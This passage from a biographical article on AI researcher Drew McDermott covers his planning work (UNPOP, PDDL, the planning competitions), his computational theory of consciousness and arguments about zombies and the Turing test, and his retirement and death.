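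The first Roomba vacuum cleaners, which Brooks's company iRobot began selling in 2002, had no map and covered the floor by bouncing around it. From 2015, the more expensive models built a map and cleaned in orderly rows. This change is some evidence for McDermott's view, since it is close to his recommendation to add a small amount of planning to reflexes that already work.

Several of McDermott's doctoral students worked on the same problem. James Firby designed "reactive action packages", each of which holds several methods for one task. The robot keeps choosing among them based on sensor readings until a test shows that the task is done. Thomas Dean, who moved to Brown University, worked with Mark Boddy on anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever the robot has to act and improve it if there is more time. McDermott himself tried combining planning and reflex in *Transformational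 Planning of Reactive Behavior* (1992). His robot starts with a default plan that already includes sensing, so it can act at once while a planner looks for ways to transform the plan and improve it. He tested the system in a simple simulated world, which Brooks would not have accepted as a test.

In 1990 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence elected McDermott to its first group of Fellows. He chaired Yale's computer science department from 1991 to 1995.

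### Estimating the work that remains

In 1996 McDermott published a new method for classical planning, the problem that he had said nobody worked on any more. *Using Regression-Match Graphs to Control Search in Planning* (McDermott 1999), a longer account, explains what he thought had gone wrong. Planners often searched through thousands of partial plans to solve problems that looked simple, because they had no good estimate of how much work each partial plan still needed. Most planners of the time also left the order of steps open for as long as possible, so they never had a complete description of the world partway through a plan to compare with the goal.

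McDermott's planner, UNPOP, builds its plan from the first action onward, so it can always compute the exact situation that the plan so far would produce. It then reasons backward from the goal to estimate what is left. Suppose a robot is in room A, a ball is in room B, and the goal is to have the ball in A. The robot can go from one room to the other, pick up a ball in the room where it is, and drop a ball that it is holding. The estimate works like this:

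1. The ball is not in A. Dropping it there would achieve the goal, but the robot has to be holding the ball and be in A. It is already in A, so only the holding is missing.
2. Picking up the ball in B would achieve that. The ball is there, but the robot isn't.
3. Going from A to B would achieve that, and the robot can do it now.

That makes three actions. The real plan needs four, because the robot has to come back. The estimate treats "the robot is in A" as settled and ignores the fact that going to B undoes it. UNPOP repeats the calculation after each action it considers, so the missing step soon shows up:

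| Situation | Estimate | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 |
| Robot has gone to B | 3 | 3 |
| Robot has picked up the ball | 2 | 2 |
| Robot has returned to A | 1 | 1 |
| Robot has dropped the ball | 0 | 0 |

The error still causes a problem because the necessary first move leaves the estimate at 3. A search that accepted only actions that lower the estimate would never leave room A.

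Héctor Geffner and Blai Bonet, at Simón Bolívar University in Caracas, arrived at the same idea independently and published a version with Gábor Loerincs in 1997. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, credit both lines of work and give a compact formula. Let *g*(*p*) be the estimated cost of making a fact *p* true. If *p* is true already, the cost is 0. Otherwise:

*g*(*p*) = the minimum, over all actions that make *p* true, of 1 + the sum of *g*(*r*) for every precondition *r* of that action

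The estimate for the whole problem is the sum of *g* over all the goals. Even if the planner ignores what actions undo, finding the shortest plan can still take impractically long. Adding the separate estimates avoids that search, but it introduces an error in the opposite direction by counting shared actions more than once. If there are ten balls in B and the robot can carry any number at once, the formula gives 3 for each ball, or 30 in total, because it counts the move to B each time. The real plan takes 22 actions: ten to pick the balls up, ten to drop them and two to go there and back.

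A planner that relies on this sum may therefore miss the shortest plan. Bonet and Geffner also tried using only the estimate for the hardest goal, which is never too high. But that estimate is 3 whether there are ten balls or one, and they found it almost useless on problems with many independent goals.

UNPOP handled variables differently from Bonet and Geffner's planners in Caracas. If a step required a key to be at a certain place, UNPOP looked for a key that was already there and provisionally chose it. Bonet and Geffner's planners, like most others, began by writing out every action for every combination of objects. They were much faster than UNPOP, which Bonet and Geffner thought might be partly because they used C while McDermott used Lisp, though UNPOP accepted a richer description of actions. McDermott reported that UNPOP solved many problems with very little search in domains where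 goals don't interfere with each other much. Hoffmann wrote in *FF* that the most successful automatic planner in the 2000 competition also searched forward from the start and estimated distances by ignoring what actions undo.

### PDDL and the 1998 competition

Planners were hard to compare because each group had its own notation and test problems. McDermott helped found the AI Planning Systems conference and chaired the committee that organized a competition for its 1998 meeting in Pittsburgh. The other members were Malik Ghallab from France, Adele Howe of Colorado State, Craig Knoblock of the Information Sciences Institute in California, Ashwin Ram of Georgia Tech, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, Daniel Weld of the University of Washington and David Wilkins of SRI. The committee's manual, *PDDL*, adapted the notation of UCPOP, a planner from Weld's group. The members hoped a common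 language would encourage people to test planners against each other on standard problems.

PDDL divides a planning task into two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions, each with its precondition and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the facts true at the start and the goal. Here is the example with the ball, with question marks in front of the variables:

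```
(define (domain porter)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room ball)
  (:predicates (robot-at ?r - room)
               (ball-at ?b - ball ?r - room)
               (holding ?b - ball))
  (:action go
    :parameters (?from ?to - room)
    :precondition (robot-at ?from)
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
  (:action pick
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (ball-at ?b ?r))
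    :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (ball-at ?b ?r))))
  (:action drop
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (holding ?b))
    :effect (and (ball-at ?b ?r) (not (holding ?b)))))

(define (problem fetch)
  (:domain porter)
  (:objects a b - room ball1 - ball)
  (:init (robot-at a) (ball-at ball1 b))
  (:goal (ball-at ball1 a)))
```

The heuristic estimator ignores the effects marked `not`. The file contains no advice on how to solve the problem. Mystery, one of the 1998 domains, was a delivery problem with places renamed as foods, vehicles as pleasures and cargo as pains. The renaming baffles people but makes no difference to a conventional planner.

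Five planners competed. Four entered the main track, which used simple actions like those above, and two, one of them also in the main track, entered a track for more complex actions. In the main track the planners faced 140 problems in the first round and 15 in the second. The organizers recorded how many problems each planner solved, its average time on those, and how often it was the fastest or found the shortest plan. Bonet and Geffner reproduce these results:

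| Planner | Round 1: solved | Average seconds | Fastest | Shortest plan | Round 2: solved | Average seconds | Fastest | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLACKBOX | 63 | 1.49 | 16 | 55 | 8 | 2.46 | 3 | 6 |
| HSP | 82 | 35.48 | 19 | 61 | 9 | 25.87 | 1 | 5 |
| IPP | 63 | 7.40 | 29 | 49 | 11 | 17.37 | 3 | 8 |
| STAN | 64 | 55.41 | 24 | 47 | 7 | 1.33 | 5 | 4 |

HSP was Bonet and Geffner's planner. The other three were built on Graphplan, a method from 1995 that had made planning much faster. No planner was best on every measure. HSP solved the most problems in the first round and IPP the most in the second. The average times are hard to compare because each covers only the problems that the planner solved, so solving a few difficult ones could raise a planner's average. The plan lengths are not quite a fair comparison either, because the Graphplan planners minimized the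 number of time steps, each of which could include several actions, rather than the number of actions. Still, HSP's fairly new approach had performed competitively with the best planners of the day, and everybody could see this because all four planners had used the same input files.

Fahiem Bacchus cut PDDL down for the 2000 competition. According to *PDDL papers*, a page kept by ICAPS, the planning conference's successor, he left out some features because nobody had used them in 1998. These included numerical quantities and hierarchical actions, which break down into smaller actions as tasks had in NASL. McDermott later wrote that PDDL had succeeded with planners that work action by action but "went nowhere for hierarchical planners".

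Researchers now also use PDDL to test language models. In "The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models", Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave three models PDDL files and asked for plans. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. But all three models did worse when meaningless names replaced the ordinary ones, the test McDermott proposed in 1976.

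### Actions that take time

In the original PDDL, actions are instantaneous. For the 2002 competition, Maria Fox and Derek Long extended the language to PDDL2.1, adding numbers, measures of a plan's quality, and "durative actions", which take time. McDermott was on the committee. In *PDDL2.1*, McDermott (2003) praises Fox and Long for getting the committee to agree on anything and calls the measures of quality probably the most important innovation, but he considers the concept of durative actions flawed.

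He argued that it covers two different things. Some actions take a fixed time, such as flying from New York to London. Others take a time that depends on the situation, such as a robot cleaning a warehouse, where the time depends on how messy the warehouse is. Under PDDL2.1, an action can't be stopped once it has started. This seems harmless for a flight, since a passenger can't do much else anyway, but it means the robot has to keep cleaning until the warehouse is clean.

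Other durative actions, such as boiling water, last as long as the planner chooses, within limits. PDDL2.1 treats the robot as "executing" the boiling until the robot decides to stop. McDermott asked what happens if the robot gets locked out of the kitchen. The water would go on boiling, but PDDL2.1 cannot express this. One can require the robot to stay in the kitchen, but then a plan in which it leaves without ending the boiling is invalid.

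McDermott preferred to describe boiling as an autonomous process. It runs whenever its conditions are true, whatever the robot is doing, and the robot controls it indirectly, for instance by turning the stove on or off. By his account, Fox and Long had agreed with him in committee and worked out a precise meaning for such processes, but the majority thought this was too big a change. Durative actions were the compromise, and it seemed to McDermott that most planners could handle only the fixed kind.

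In the same issue of the journal, David Smith of NASA disagreed with both sides. In "The Case for Durative Actions" he argued against the view, which he attributed to Fox and Long, that an action with a duration is only shorthand for an instantaneous start, a process and an instantaneous stop. He thought this view ignored how people model and run complex systems, and he wanted durative actions to be richer than those in PDDL2.1.

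McDermott's wider complaint was that the committee had designed the language around existing planners. PDDL2.1 allows a term like `(amount-in tank1)`, which stands for a number, but not `(top cylinder-3)`, which stands for part of an object. This is because many planners begin by writing out every action for every object. A function such as "the midpoint of two locations" would give them endless new locations, since one can always take the midpoint of a midpoint. McDermott thought the language should allow functions anyway, and that a planner should skip any problem it couldn't handle.

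He was partly right about how PDDL would develop. PDDL3.1, the language of the 2008 competition, allowed functions that stand for objects. Fox and Long put processes into a separate extension called PDDL+. But McDermott had also predicted that durative actions of variable length were "headed for extinction", and they are still in the language. The lockout example shows a gap in what PDDL2.1 can describe, but the majority's caution was reasonable because the competition needed a language that entrants could use that year.

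### Vocabularies and proteins

From about 2000 McDermott returned to logic to work on the semantic web, a plan to publish data on the web in a form that programs can use. Different sites describe the same things in different vocabularies, so their data has to be translated. With his students Dejing Dou and Peishen Qi, McDermott built OntoMerge, which combines two vocabularies, adds axioms that connect them, and deduces statements in one from statements in the other. For example, if one family-history site records husbands and wives and another only spouses, an axiom can state that anyone's husband is also their spouse. The axioms were written in Web-PDDL, a notation derived from the planning language. Deduction suited this task, despite McDermott's 1987 conclusions about reasoning in general. He also worked on proteins with the Yale bioinformatician Mark Gerstein and Gerstein's student Kevin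 Yip. In 2008 they published a system for finding positions in a protein that tend to change together during evolution, which can be a sign that they touch or work together. In 2009 Yip, McDermott, Gerstein and Philip Kim published a paper on predicting interactions between proteins, between their larger segments, and between individual amino acids. They trained a program on all three levels together, and its predictions improved when it could use what it learned at each level for the others.

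## Consciousness, retirement and remembrance, 2001–2022

As a child, McDermott realized that computers, then called electronic brains, have no part that thinks, and he concluded that living brains probably don't either. Decades later, *Mind and Mechanism* (McDermott, 2001) extended this idea from thinking to experience. Few AI researchers worked on consciousness, and McDermott thought most of them preferred better-defined, less controversial problems.

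The theory is in McDermott's third chapter, *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*. He wanted to explain why red things look one way to people and green things another, not what it is to be awake, to pay attention or to be able to report what one is doing. Philosophers call such qualities of experience qualia, and David Chalmers calls explaining them the "hard problem" of consciousness. A computer can distinguish red from green, but at first thought neither color seems to look any way to it.

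McDermott started from the premise that the brain is a computer, in a broad sense of the word. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he counted neural networks as one kind of computational system among many. His argument for the premise begins with leeches, which have very simple nervous systems. Scientists can map parts of such a system and model what happens there as computation, and they see no sign of experience in it. As far as anyone understands the brains of mammals, the events in them don't seem different in kind. He therefore predicted that scientists would one day have to explain consciousness without any special ingredient, and he warned readers who found this preposterous that they might not be able to follow him further.

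### A robot that models itself

McDermott began with free will as a preliminary exercise. He imagined a robot that predicts what will happen around it and so needs a symbol for itself in its predictions. He called the symbol R and warned that it implied nothing about a "self", in keeping with his earlier complaint about wishful mnemonics.

Suppose the robot is standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. Its model, in which R stands for the robot itself, predicts that the bomb will explode and destroy R, which has no plans to move. A standing order to avoid damage makes the robot look for a better plan, and it rolls away. Every step has a cause, but the robot can't represent all of them, because its own predicting is one of the steps. If it tried to simulate R, the simulation would reach the point where R simulates R, and it would never finish. It can only conclude that R will survive if it rolls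 away and won't if it stays. So the robot has to treat the bomb's behavior as caused and its own next action as still open. McDermott proposed that free will is just deciding by means of a causal model in which the system's symbol for itself is "marked as exempt from causality".

One complaint is that this definition confuses having free will with believing that one has it. McDermott replied that the belief in his definition is about exemption from causal laws, so the definition isn't circular. He agreed that it was disappointing, but said nobody had explained what else freedom could be in a world governed by physics. He also worried that one could treat moral intuitions in the same way. He was reassured that accepting his own account had not changed how he thought about his actions.

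The argument has a gap. A program can leave its next action blank because it hasn't computed it yet, without representing that action as uncaused. McDermott himself allowed that a robot might believe everything it does is caused. His example does show that even such a robot needs reasons for choosing one action over another.

Those reasons have to end somewhere. In another of his examples, a robot is looking for a baby in a burning house. It can explain that it took one corridor and not the other because there was less fire there, but it can't explain why it doesn't want to be destroyed, because its designers made that preference basic. Its aversion to heat is basic too. The robot may decide to stay in the fire for now, but the sensor readings keep drawing its attention, and it classifies them as bad in themselves. McDermott called this "something like a quale of unpleasantness". Unpleasantness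 is only one aspect of experience, since a throbbing pain and a shooting pain can be equally unpleasant and still feel different.

To take the argument further, he turned to perception. A robot lowers a stick into water, sees it bend, then feels it and finds it straight. It can easily correct its first report. But to report that the stick *appeared* bent, it has to keep the output of its vision system and treat it as a fact about that system, not about the stick. Archer fish, which shoot down insects with drops of water, probably never notice the distortion because evolution has built the correction into their eyesight. People keep access to perceptions they don't believe, which helps them learn when their senses mislead them.

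The robot could also be given color filters like those in the human eye. The part of it that talks could use judgments about which colors are similar, but would have no access to the filters. Asked how it knows that a house is green, the robot could only answer that the house looks like other green things, without analyzing the resemblance any further. It would therefore describe green much as people do, as a quality one recognizes but can't define. Even if the robot had access to the raw numbers and saw colors as strings of bits, its explanation would still have to stop somewhere, because it couldn't explain how it distinguished a 1 from a 0.

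Free choice, basic preferences and indefinable colors are all features of the robot's self-model, its representation of itself. Having a self-model isn't mysterious, since even a computer that lists itself in an inventory of office furniture has a very simple one. In the robot's richer model, "I" is the one who chooses, dislikes heat and sees green. The robot can't step outside this model, even if it understands exactly how the model works. McDermott thought the model partly creates the self it describes, and compared this to a computer file, which is only scattered blocks of data until another block specifies how they fit together.

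Self-models needn't be accurate. One day McDermott found the bathroom on his floor closed for cleaning and used the one on the floor below. He was surprised that a familiar sign was missing, and when he left, he set off for his office as if he were still upstairs. He would have answered correctly if asked where he was, but something else was guiding his movements. He suspected that this also happens on ordinary days, when the self-model can supply a decision to explain what the body did.

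### Is a model of experience an experience?

McDermott called the result virtual consciousness to distinguish it from real consciousness "until proven otherwise", then claimed that the two are the same. A machine with the right kind of self-model would be conscious, and outside observers could in principle find out whether it had one. Even a thermostat would be conscious if it modeled itself in terms of sensations, though only of the temperature readings that reached its self-model. An intelligent robot would also have something like emotions. Fear, for example, combines a belief that something is likely to happen, a preference that it won't, and a peculiar sensation.

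McDermott thought that conversational programs could become much more sophisticated without becoming conscious. On his theory, a chatbot's remarks about its feelings don't settle whether it has any, and researchers would have to look for a self-model behind them.

The strongest objection to McDermott's theory is that a model of experience is not experience. The philosopher Joseph Levine describes an "explanatory gap" in which a physical theory may account for everything that happens in the brain when someone sees red without explaining why seeing red feels the way it does. Ned Block separates access consciousness, in which information is available to guide thought and action, from phenomenal consciousness, in which something is felt. By this standard, McDermott had explained only access consciousness. William Lycan also thought that consciousness involves a mind monitoring itself, but he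 held that monitoring can only make someone aware of a quale that was already there. McDermott rejected this and held that self-modeling creates the quale.

McDermott conceded that no computational theory could explain why the "stop" light looks like this and the "go" light like that. He argued that such a theory instead explains why people can't help believing in these qualities, "and therefore why there is nothing else to explain". He also thought it was meaningless to ask whether one person's red is another's green, since each quale exists only within one self-model. He wrote that a data structure doesn't have to be green to support a belief in greenness, just as a book about Godzilla doesn't have to be taller than a building. The comparison is awkward because Godzilla doesn't exist, while McDermott insisted that consciousness does. He said consciousness is real in the way that life is,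 although life consists of chemical reactions.

The case for treating virtual and real consciousness as the same depends on evidence that McDermott admitted "doesn't actually exist yet". He expected scientists to find such self-models in human brains and use them to explain every report of a sensation. In *Dodging the explanatory gap–or bridging it*, McDermott (2007) used this prediction against Block. He argued that once there is a computational theory of access consciousness, it will not include Block's additional kind of consciousness, and people will find it hard to keep believing in that kind. He also argued that talk of what an experience is like will carry little weight if nobody can find a subject for whom it is like anything.

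Block could fairly answer that a theory of access would leave out phenomenal consciousness whether or not it exists. But if the theory explains everything people say about their experiences, including their insistence that the theory has missed something, then phenomenal consciousness isn't needed to explain why they say it.

McDermott developed this point in his writing about zombies, which in philosophy are beings that behave and function exactly like people but experience nothing. Chalmers holds that zombies are conceivable even if the laws of nature rule them out. McDermott (2013) replied in *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies* by working through what a zombie's life would contain. He put an asterisk in front of each mental word that might not fully apply to a zombie. A zombie's asterisked pain makes it want the pain to stop, distracts it, and gives a torturer power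 over it. If a zombie named Harry scrapes a parked van, he is exactly as likely to leave a note as the human Harry. Zombie philosophers write papers about the explanatory gap and argue over whether zombies are conceivable.

McDermott then imagined a visitor who tells a zombie that its inner life is empty. The zombie asks whether colors would be more vibrant, or Brahms more beautiful, if it were like the visitor. The visitor has to answer no, because everything would seem exactly as it does now. McDermott concluded that the concept of a zombie, worked out in full, is just the concept of a person.

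Defenders of zombies reply that zombies lack experience by definition. McDermott compared them to people who believe that dollar bills have intrinsic value and imagine a world where the bills lack it but everyone treats them the same way. Nothing is missing from that world, because bills have value only because people attach value to them. The comparison persuades readers who already think that experience resembles the value of money, but defenders of zombies dispute that resemblance.

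Chalmers accepts that his zombie twin would defend the reality of conscious experience in the same words he does, and would be wrong. He therefore needs some reason to think he isn't in the twin's position, but the twin would also give any reason he could put into words. McDermott wrote that he saw no reason why he couldn't be a zombie himself.

The theory also led him back to logic. In a later paper listed on PhilPeople, he used logic as a neutral notation for what a mind represents, including the difference between how things appear and how they are. This was a more modest use of logic than the logicists had made.

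### Ethics, a lookup table and the singularity

McDermott (2011), in *What Matters to a Machine?*, argued that automating ethical behavior is extremely difficult and would require solving all the other problems of AI, which might still not be enough. The editors, Anderson and Anderson (2011), explain his reason in *Introduction*. He saw the typical ethical dilemma as a temptation, in which somebody knows what is right but wants to do something else. He traced such dilemmas, and the regret that follows them, to the peculiar design of the human brain, which he thought virtually impossible to automate.

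Anderson and Anderson report the objection that few ethicists would accept this definition. Ethicists usually mean a case in which several actions are possible and it isn't clear which is right. A machine could help with such cases without ever being tempted, and people who want safe machines would presumably prefer one that never is. But if McDermott was right about temptation, that machine would give correct answers about ethics without facing the conflict that makes ethics hard for people.

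His last major paper in this area concerned the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to identify the program. Block had argued in 1981 that passing the test doesn't prove intelligence. A one-hour conversation allows only a finite number of exchanges, so programmers could in theory store a sensible reply to every possible one. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would pass, but Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, which the journal *Minds and Machines* published in 2014, tried to show that the table might be intelligent after all. His argument runs as follows:

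1. Start with a program that models the mind of a person, whom he calls Aunt Bertha, well enough to pass the test. Anyone who thinks such a program is impossible has no need of Block's argument.
2. Limit each message to 500 characters. There are then about 10³⁶⁷ possible opening messages. Rewrite the program with a separate branch for each.
3. Within a branch the message is already known, so compute Aunt Bertha's reply in advance and store it, along with the change in what she believes.
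4. Do the same for the next message in every branch, and continue until the hour runs out.

The result is equivalent to Block's table. The program's behavior never changes along the way, and McDermott saw no plausible point at which its intelligence could have disappeared. He concluded that if the original program has mental states, the table does too.

The third step is a problem because computing the replies in advance seems to mean running Aunt Bertha's program on every possible message. Block could answer that the thinking happens then and the table only plays back the results. McDermott called the transformations "perfectly mindless", but this one seems to include all of Aunt Bertha's thinking. He considered the Turing test's influence on AI research mostly negative and was not trying to defend the test itself.

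In 2012 he also replied to Chalmers's essay on the singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than people will design still more intelligent machines, causing an intelligence explosion. McDermott cited the widely held conjecture that P≠NP, which implies that no program can quickly solve every large case of certain common problems. Two critics accepted the conjecture but answered that an explosion only requires programs to improve until they vastly outperform people. One of them reported that McDermott agreed.

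### Retirement, fiction and death

In February 2018, McDermott was to introduce a Yale faculty discussion on the near future of AI and what it might mean, according to the Rivendell Institute's *CONSCIENTIOUS Machines* (2018). He retired that year. Wilkinson (2018) reported in *School Notes* that in May the university honored 21 retiring members of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

When McDermott retired, colleagues said he had "placed foggy questions of philosophy on crisp computational footings" and clarified planning and reasoning with "hard logic". The second description fits much of his work, though he also spent part of his career explaining what logic couldn't do. The colleagues added that his attempts to make machines intelligent had helped people understand their own intelligence. Beecher & Bennett quote these remarks in the family's obituary without naming the colleagues.

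McDermott had long written comic verse, bad puns and fanciful stories. He eventually decided to take fiction seriously and joined a writers' group, where he worked on short stories and began a science fiction novel. Serious health problems often interrupted his activities, but he finished the novel shortly before his death. He died at 72 on May 25, 2022, according to the obituary, though the date May 26 also appears online.

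After his death, his family wrote of his creativity, fairness and dry humor, and of a "scrupulous regard for the truth" in his work and teaching. A member of his writers' group remembered the worlds he invented, each with its own laws, technology and history, and added, "And in the middle of all that, he was funny!"
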